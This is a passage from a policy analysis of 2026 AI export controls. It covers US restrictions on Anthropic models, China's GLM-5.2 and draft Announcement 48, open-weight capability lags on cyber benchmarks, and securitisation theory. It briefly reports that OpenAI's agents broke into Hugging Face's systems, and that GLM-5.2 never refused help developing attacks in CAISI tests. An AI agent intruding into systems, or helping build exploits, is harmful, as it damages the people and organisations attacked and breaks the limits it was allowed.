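In this model, a state without developers is only a customer, and its interests are the opposite of a developer state's. A foreign substitute undermines an American restriction, but it also keeps the customer's systems running after a cut-off, so the customer wants s to be high. The Indian Express opinion article *US gatekeeping AI will only lead to diffusion* draws this conclusion for India. It recommends that Delhi commit to its own models, "however imperfect", and use the size of the Indian market to deal with several foreign suppliers at once.

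Weaker models may be enough for much of a customer's work. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes a legal research system that runs on small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, though the system's developer still uses the best American models to write and test its code. Europe could supply itself for such routine tasks. It would still want access to frontier models for defence, intelligence and cybersecurity, where second-best tools are a serious handicap.

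### What a restriction costs

The June directive gives some idea of what goes into C. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. A rule against foreign nationals makes American laboratories less attractive to these researchers, even those it doesn't cover. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, called this a paradox, since global talent had helped build the lead the directive was meant to protect.

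Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world in a post to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". This is a loss of influence, made more significant by Palantir's close ties to the US government.

The evidence on sales is weaker. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the directive, and the low price of Chinese models may explain some of the growth. Large customers also often buy directly from American developers, and OpenRouter's figures would not include those sales. The figures show that foreign buyers have alternatives to American models, but not how many switched because of the eighteen-day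 directive.

### When one state's controls change another's

Suppose a state does not restrict its developers because their models have close substitutes, with s at 0.9. If a rival then restricts its own models, fewer substitutes are available, s falls to 0.3, and the value of restricting rises from −40 to +20. The rival's controls have made it worthwhile for the first state to adopt controls too, even with no change in the danger and no desire to imitate.

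Two such states facing each other have two stable outcomes. Either both restrict or neither does, and in both cases neither state gains by changing course alone. The weakest-link problem has the same structure. Here, though, a leader far enough ahead can start the move to restriction, because it gains from restricting regardless of what the follower does. The follower may have seen no point in holding back its own weaker model while anyone could rent a better American one, but that reason disappears once the United States withdraws the better model.

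But a rival's restriction also increases the sales a state would lose by restricting, because the excluded customers start looking for a new supplier. If C rises from 50 to 75 while s falls to 0.3, the net value is −5, and the second state does better to stay open and take the customers. American controls could therefore push China towards controls or away from them, depending on whether it cares more about the harm it could prevent or the market it could win.

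A restriction can also undermine itself over time. Farrell and Newman expect that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to do without them. In their example, an American decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. In the model, a restriction worth +30 at s = 0.2 is worth −10 if the excluded states respond by building substitutes that raise s to 0.6.

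Graylin and Rosenwasser believe this has already happened with chips. They argue that three years of American controls did not open a lasting gap and may have sped up the development of a cheaper Chinese alternative. The timing is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the controls. In the long run, allies may matter more than rivals. Farrell and Newman think the United States is most likely to lose its network power if Western European states build alternatives, which they have the means to do but have so far seen little need for.

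### GLM-5.2 arrives

The follower's incentives became visible almost at once. On 13 June, the day after the directive, the Beijing company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its coding service. On 16 June it published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). In release notes quoted by SemiAnalysis, Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

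Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply to Washington. They also cite two other releases from the same weeks. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They say none of this was coincidence. That claim is too strong for the models themselves, because a model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained in a day. Z.ai may have brought its launch forward or adjusted its wording, but only Sakana's slogan, as quoted, mentions export controls.

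Z.ai had good commercial reasons for openness in any case. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a testing body inside the US Commerce Department, which also issued the June directive.) By August, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai had little foreign business to protect and could win much more. Investors seem to have agreed, since its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to about $65 billion in mid-July.

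The release mattered for American policy only if GLM-5.2 could do what the restricted models could do. CAISI compared it with several American models on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CTF Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
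| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was clearly a partial substitute, scoring 37 per cent of Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench and 60 per cent on CTF Archive. These ratios are not values of s, but if they were, with R = 100 and C = 50, ExploitBench would give +13 and CTF Archive −10. Two reasonable tests by the same agency would then put the same policy on opposite sides of the break-even point, so officials would have trouble settling by measurement whether to restrict a model.

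The table also raises a problem for the directive, because Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, an American model that was probably the best substitute available to foreigners in June. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on one test and lost to it on the other. CAISI ran these tests with the developers' outer safeguards turned off, so they measure the models' skill rather than what an ordinary customer could have obtained. It also tested Mythos Preview, not Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Even so, these figures are better evidence than Anthropic's own word that the two companies' models were comparable.

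### How far open-weight models lag

GLM-5.2 was only one model at one time, but several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general, usually by finding the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the index, up slightly from three months and about 7 points in its October 2025 estimate. The uncertainty is large enough that the error range for the score of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the May data, overlaps with that of GPT-5.5 Pro.

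A lag measured in months can understate how far open models trail closed ones. It compares an open model with the older closed model it has just matched, whereas a lag in points compares it with today's leader, which may have jumped ahead since. Epoch notes that 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction using a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, as high as a closed model 3.4 months older, while Fable 5 scored 60.

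The most careful comparison on cybersecurity comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer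 such tests. The network tests also lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill the institute had seen, and it warns that open models may not match those jumps as quickly as they caught up with the closed models of February. A later estimate, dated 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. If Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

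Others dispute the size of the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an apparent lag of four months would be nearer eight. The private results could exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly. Cloutier and colleagues, who cover the AI industry, were more impressed by open models, writing in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had earned Anthropic its money.

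### From months to harm

These figures don't give s, because a model six months behind might allow nearly all of a certain kind of harm or almost none of it. In a report dated 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An open model is already good enough for attacks of that kind, so s is close to 1. Finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system is much harder, so s may be close to 0 for a model six months behind. Two governments that look at the same Chinese model can therefore reach different values of s because they are worried about different attacks.

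Price and safeguards also matter. One full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either Anthropic model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open model, so an attacker could afford dozens of attempts for the price of one with any of the other models. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban customers, but nobody can do either once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests, but CAISI found that it never refused to help develop an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks used to test this.

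States whose models trail the best may still have reason to restrict them. If an American developer blocks criminals from using its better model, they can't easily use it in place of GLM-5.2. Withholding the weights of a second-best model might then prevent real harm, and the case for doing so would be stronger than the model's ranking suggests.

American policy has not followed this reasoning either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models so far. A policy based only on risk would be unlikely to exclude them, since their release can't be undone. One possible explanation is that American companies lead in closed models but trail Chinese companies in open ones, so the United States is a follower looking for users in the open market. This is a guess, because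 the framework's text is unpublished.

### What a few months are worth

A short delay gives defenders a head start, which AISI calls "preparation time". That head start can be worth having even if foreign models catch up within half a year.

Suppose defenders with early access fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed about 34 per cent of the original flaws after four months and about 52 per cent after seven. Those flaws stay fixed even if every attacker then obtains an equally good model. The formula above does not capture this benefit because it holds s constant, whereas in practice s starts low and rises as rivals catch up.

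Defenders appear to use such a lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Mythos, which it described as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. After a flaw is disclosed, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. The Firefox result shows how an attacker can exploit the delay between those steps.

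A lead matters more in a contest than in ordinary commerce. A company that writes its marketing copy with a model from last winter loses very little. But *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that a brief advantage in tools can be decisive when a defender has to protect every part of a large system and an attacker needs only one way in. It makes the same argument about military work, intelligence and financial trading. The essay estimates that GLM-5.2 is five to six months behind Mythos and Fable, and it rejects the view, which it describes as gaining ground in Europe, that such a small gap makes access to American models unnecessary.

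The lead helps only defenders who have the model. The same essay notes that the American shutdown interrupted Project Glasswing's repair work. While Mythos 5 was off for everyone, defenders lost time and foreign laboratories kept training. The exemptions of 26 June made better use of the lead by restoring the model to approved American organisations, but they did not help defenders abroad, such as a hospital in Lyon.

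Some people doubt that defenders benefit more from secrecy than from openness. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. If Papadatos is right about hospitals, their slowness also limits how much a lead of a few months can help them.

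All this gives the leading state a reason to restrict each new model only until foreign models catch up. The staged release of GPT-5.6 looks something like this.

### What followers do when they catch up

A defender of the convergence thesis can accept nearly all of this and reply that positions change. On this view, Z.ai gives its weights away because it is behind. Once it has a model as capable as the best American one, and foreign customers willing to pay for it, it will have as much to lose from openness as Anthropic, and its government will have as much to fear. Differences in position would then only delay similar controls, by less than a year if AISI's figures hold for the next generation of models.

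This reply conflates reaching the level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous with catching up to the leader. A follower usually does the first earlier. Suppose a Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos Preview when American companies are already selling something better worldwide. Beijing would then face as great a danger as Washington did in April 2026, but substitutes would be plentiful. The convergence thesis predicts a restriction at that point, whereas the position account predicts that a government would normally wait until its own developers led or its rival closed access.

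China's October proposal of export controls, complete with draft thresholds, is early evidence that favours convergence more than one might expect. That same month, Epoch still estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber. If Chinese laboratories as a whole were that far behind, Beijing moved before it had caught up. The position account can explain this, but only in combination with other parts of the model. Washington had begun to choose who could use the newest American models, which lowers s for everyone else. Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Some Chinese laboratories may have better unpublished models, in which case the open-weight lag is a poor guide to China's position.

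The reply also assumes that a state in the leader's position will use that position, but Farrell and Newman's cases show that states don't always do so. The United States sat at the centre of the internet for decades and did not shut other states out of it. The European Union had a hub on its territory, SWIFT, which is headquartered near Brussels. But EU financial regulation was fragmented, and the EU could control SWIFT only when its member states, prodded by Washington, agreed unanimously on formal sanctions.

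## The case that politics and institutions decide

Legal limits and American leaders' preferences helped keep the United States from shutting other states out of the internet. Law and politics may explain AI controls in the same way. On this view, officials choose which risks to treat as matters of national security, and existing law limits what they can do about them. Two governments with the same developers, rivals and test results could therefore act differently, and so could one government at different times.

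### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation theory tries to explain how officials make that choice. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish scholar Ole Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise. A minister who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. In Wæver's words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." He warned that people in power can use such declarations to gain control of an issue.

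Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security*, distinguish securitisation from politicisation. People argue in public about a politicised issue, and the government settles it through ordinary laws and budgets. To securitise an issue, someone has to present it as a threat to survival and so take it out of "normal politics". The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. The threat may be real, but in their theory that does not determine whether a government treats it as a security matter.

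The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* collects complaints that the theory's founders never explained who the audience is or how to tell when it has agreed. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him the formal consent he needed. One scholar has proposed treating a policy change as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. That would make the theory circular here, because the policy change is what needs explaining.

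RUSI applies the theory to who may use frontier models, when and on what terms. It notes that people now call models "capabilities", and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI accepts that these models deserve some attention from security officials, but objects that a small group decides access on terms that outsiders cannot see. A phrase such as "trusted partner" sounds technical, but RUSI regards it as a political label because no published standard defines it.

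The June directive does not fit the theory well. Lutnick made his national security claim in a private letter, using powers that Congress had delegated in 2018, so he did not have to persuade an audience first. Many cyber experts and European politicians objected once they heard of the directive, and he withdrew it after eighteen days. RUSI's description better fits the quieter arrangements that followed, because officials can influence who gets a new model by persuading only the developer.

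Anthropic had also made the security case before the government did, when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed mandatory testing before release and a government power to block unsafe models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount. He had in mind something like drug approval, but within days the government used export law to block Anthropic's models.

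### One country, three policies

Countries differ in their politics, industry and rivals all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these explains their controls. Following one country over time removes some of this difficulty. From January 2025 to June 2026, the United States had the leading developers and saw China as its main rival, yet its policy on AI models changed direction twice.

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists the dangers that concerned officials, including chemical and biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to many countries.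 Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could have deployed their weights without a licence, except in countries under an arms embargo.

The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because its drafters saw no point in restricting something that foreigners could match with a free download. It also gave many countries an allocation of chips, and officials would normally refuse a licence for more. AI Frontiers notes that the rule put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe.

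On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason concerns whether a model can help someone make a weapon. On the same day, the Commerce Department warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and letting American chips train Chinese models. Its officials still saw China as a threat but no longer thought controlling model weights was the right response.

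These reasons concern the downsides of restriction, which also matter in the account based on market position. But those downsides were already visible in January, and the main change by May was that different people were weighing them.

The light-touch period that followed lasted about a year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulation", and in December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* quotes him as saying of the industry, "You don't want rules to get in the way of a beautiful baby."

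Officials kept talking about security in this period. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts 55 uses of the word in the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that national security had become a nearly irresistible argument against regulation, because it turned policy choices into questions of national survival. Amazon, for example, told the government that the country's economic and security interests "are best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". This too is securitisation, but here the threat is losing to China and the remedy is to leave companies alone. So a government that treats AI as a security matter may restrict its developers or free them from rules, depending on which threat it fears.

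### Why the policy turned again in 2026

One explanation for the second change is that the models became much better at hacking. CSIS argues that the administration remains committed to deregulation but that the limits of this commitment appear "precisely when a frontier model crosses a capability threshold". The timing supports this explanation. After the Mythos announcement in April, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would allow the release of models with serious security implications only after they had "been proven safe". The new interest in testing also extended well beyond the company that had built Mythos. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, as it had already done with Anthropic and OpenAI.

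Politics still affected how far the government went. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the drafters of the June executive order reportedly cut the government testing period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Nothing suggests that officials had come to think the models were less dangerous.

The other explanation starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused terms that allowed fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Chatham House says it was the first American company to receive that designation. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in July. On 5 June, a week before the export directive, the administration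 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw this as a response to the lawsuit.

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic's guardrails were too strict, whereas Commerce feared in June that they were too weak. A government worried only about misuse would have little reason to punish a company for strict guardrails, but one that wanted to decide who used the models, and for what, could object in both cases. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) gives a similar account of the year's events, in which the government sought unfettered use for itself while curtailing access abroad. But the two departments may have had different worries. Kessler's statement that Commerce issued its directive without interagency review suggests they were not working to a common plan.

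The label is also poor evidence that the Pentagon thought Anthropic's technology unsafe. According to Chatham House, the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

Between January and May 2025, the president changed and the government abandoned its control on model weights, even though the models had, if anything, improved. Risk alone cannot explain that reversal. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the president stayed the same, but the government began to restrict models as they became far better at hacking. A theory based only on who holds office has trouble explaining this second reversal. Two episodes in one country are a small sample, but they make it hard to believe that either factor alone determines policy.

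Capability better explains why controls returned at all, since officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may help explain why it received a legal order and OpenAI a request. OpenAI's willingness to cooperate does not fully explain the difference, because HSF Kramer says Anthropic had also previewed its model for the government and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Still, no published document shows that officials acted out of resentment. Trump said after a meeting at the G7 summit in June, while the directive was still in force, that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

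### Export law as the tool at hand

Institutions may also have shaped the outcome through the choice of legal tool. AI Frontiers considers it plausible that Washington wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do it. This matches the report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw both models completely.

The evidence is inconclusive. Under the directive's terms, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. When officials relaxed the order on 26 June, they let American organisations have Mythos 5 before foreign ones, so they seem to have cared about nationality for its own sake, at least by then.

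If the suggestion is right, the order singled out foreigners only because of the law available, as Christakis's account also implies. An administration with a power of recall could have had the same fear in June and treated Canadian and American customers alike. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues more broadly that without a clear statute, neither governments nor developers know how they should manage advanced systems. It describes a 269-page draft bill, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, that attempts to supply a federal framework for frontier models.

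### A classified threshold and a published one

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act already lets European officials demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. RUSI contrasts this with the American executive order, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government asks to see, and the government sees them before any other organisation or country. RUSI calls this contrast "arguably the heart of the matter", since governments on both sides of the Atlantic want access but only the Europeans have published the basis for it.

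The two systems would also work at different speeds. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the EU's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. If the same warning about a jailbreak had reached Brussels on 12 June, officials there could not have used those powers for another seven weeks. Even now, a regulator that first requests documents and then runs an evaluation is unlikely to act within 90 minutes. But a developer knows in advance what the regulator may ask for and can cite the written rules if the regulator exceeds them.

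There is a security argument for keeping cyber thresholds secret, because publishing one could reveal what an intelligence agency considers dangerous and let a developer design a model to fall just below it. RUSI concedes that some criteria may have to stay classified but thinks governments could still standardise them or write them together. The European system is also less clear than its published articles suggest. Its code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase, and developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator.

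The EU and the United States have also drawn their categories differently. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) notes that the Diffusion Rule sorted countries, while the AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. CSIS finds that nine frameworks, which include six American state bills, the EU's code and a proposal from Anthropic, all require developers to assess and reduce risks and to write and publish a safety plan. But current state bills define a catastrophe by a high number of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

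This looks like good evidence for convergence, though the agreement may be due as much to the companies as to the risks. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what developers already did. After heavy industry opposition, California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed a lighter one based on disclosure. If legislators everywhere copy the practices of the same few companies, their laws will be similar even if they disagree about the danger.

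Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China govern different things under the same names. They took official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of one another, and scored each pair by how much more often the terms appeared together than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two terms always occur together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, where one word covers both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.24).

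Such scores may reflect drafting habits more than beliefs about danger. The AI Act often repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which could account for much of the European result. Guo and Zhang also attribute a "market-liberal logic" to the United States, but that description gave no reason to expect that a cabinet secretary would order a company to cut off its foreign customers within 90 minutes. Slow-changing institutions cannot by themselves explain a policy that reversed twice in eighteen months. They better explain why an official who had decided to act used export law.

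### Who owns the developer

All these legal powers are meant for dealing with a developer that might refuse. The Pentagon's dispute arose because a private company could turn down the military's terms and then sue. The managers of a state-owned laboratory could hardly have done either. A government that owns its developer can tell it which customers to serve, so it has less need for licences or published thresholds.

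Partial ownership has less predictable effects. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention Beijing's "golden shares" in leading AI firms, which are small stakes that carry special rights. The US government took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in frontier laboratories, to be held in a public wealth fund, which has little to do with controlling access. A government that shares in a laboratory's profits also gains from its foreign sales, so ownership could make it less willing to restrict them.

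Even a state that fully owned its AI laboratories would still need some formal controls. Instructions to a laboratory do not bind a customer who resells access or a foreign company that already holds the weights, so the government needs general law to reach them. China has proposed export controls even though the state already holds shares in its developers, which suggests that Beijing does not consider those shares sufficient.

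A government can also gain much of an owner's influence over a company without buying a stake. RUSI warns that developers are easy to pressure when they negotiate one by one, without a common standard. A company that has just been called a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" preview, and one that hopes for government contracts may not want to refuse. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. Anthropic had the legal right to bring a similar challenge in June but negotiated instead.

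### Some control, sooner or later

Defenders of the convergence thesis can accept that institutions affect the form and timing of controls and still argue that the risk ensures some control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in January 2025 that Trump's team would "have to reckon with the underlying national security pressures" behind the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the same policy drivers would continue to motivate the new officials. Both forecasts looked wrong for a year. Then the administration, which had come to office opposed to AI regulation, restricted two models about two months after the Mythos announcement. This change of course is the best evidence for the defenders' argument because this was the government least likely to impose controls.

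However, "some control" can mean anything from a voluntary preview to a worldwide licence requirement. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on weights in May 2025 and did not revive it in 2026, when models were far more capable than those the Biden administration had worried about. Early government access and informal influence over the first customers have lasted longer than the June directive. Anyone who predicts that risk will produce controls needs to say which kind to expect.

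Similar controls can have different effects if governments adopt them at different times. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months. If one government restricts a model immediately and another takes six months to find the legal authority, attackers may already have an open-weight substitute by the time the second government acts.

The form of a control can also affect how long it lasts. The June shutdown affected American customers as well as foreign ones, which gave people with votes and lobbyists a reason to oppose it. Lutnick might have found it easier to keep a ban that Anthropic could have applied only to foreigners, because it would have hurt fewer Americans.

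## China's controls on its own AI models

China is the most direct test of the convergence thesis because it has strong domestic developers, is the main rival of the United States, and has very different institutions. Its officials began to tighten control over AI companies before the June directive, which helps in judging how much they borrowed from US policy.

### From Manus to Announcement 48

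In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps for a user. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the commerce ministry examined the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, then led a security review that reversed it. The NDRC ordered Meta in April to unwind the $2 billion purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. The dispute was about who could own the technology, and neither account mentions fears that Manus's agents were dangerous.

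In May, Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on how the state should regulate open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China. The experts had no power to make rules, but they discussed limiting models to domestic use some weeks before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

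By early July the commerce ministry had spent about a month in talks with leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said officials had also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

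On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft list of new export controls. The draft was milder than the July reports had suggested. It did not restrict hosted access, and officials promised fast licences for open releases. The commerce ministry says it listened to the main companies beforehand, so their objections may explain the change, though the ministry does not say what they asked for.

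### What the draft would control

The announcement would add 40 entries to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. Another law firm, Akin, notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the catalogue rests on China's foreign trade law and is separate from its controls on dual-use goods.

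The prohibited group includes technology for generating malicious code and changing it to escape detection, if it could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes high-performance agents meant for use in such systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

The restricted group is more varied. It covers AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, voiceprint recognition, translation of China's minority languages, designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced techniques, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. A model trained on "important data", a broader category than core data, would need a licence whatever its size. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions. The first is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The second is for models in which important data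 make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, provided the developer also meets several safety conditions.

The main entry for frontier models covers core technology, including weights, key checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. The entry applies if a model crosses any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk checked these thresholds against Epoch AI's estimates as of 20 October.

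| Threshold | What it measures | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Computation used in training | No released model; the largest used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Number of trained values in the model | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top ten | Rank in public evaluations | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking |

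The second threshold covers models that the first misses because of how Chinese companies build them. Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, so many use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If so, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

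A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model slightly below 2 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving toward larger models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The third threshold is the hardest to apply. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, the efficiency of its training or its "global call volume" (how often users send it requests). Chinese open-weight models account for most of the usage among top models on OpenRouter, so several would probably qualify on volume there. The threshold also uses the model's rank at the time of export, so a company could start negotiating with a foreign customer when its model ranks twelfth and need a licence by the time it delivers the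 weights.

### Four ways to take a model abroad

*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces in full the ministry's questions and answers on how the rules would treat different kinds of foreign business. The basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China.

Under this test, a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface without a licence, because the weights stay where they are. It could also install a "lightweight" version on users' own devices, although the ministry has not defined the word.

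A company that sends the weights to a foreign customer would need a licence. For technologies already on the restricted list, exporters apply for a letter of intent before serious negotiations begin, and then for the licence itself (National Law Review, 2026). That procedure would be awkward for a company that releases a new model every few months.

If the company put the weights on its own cloud servers abroad, it would still be exporting them, but it might qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says it would issue these almost as soon as a company files.

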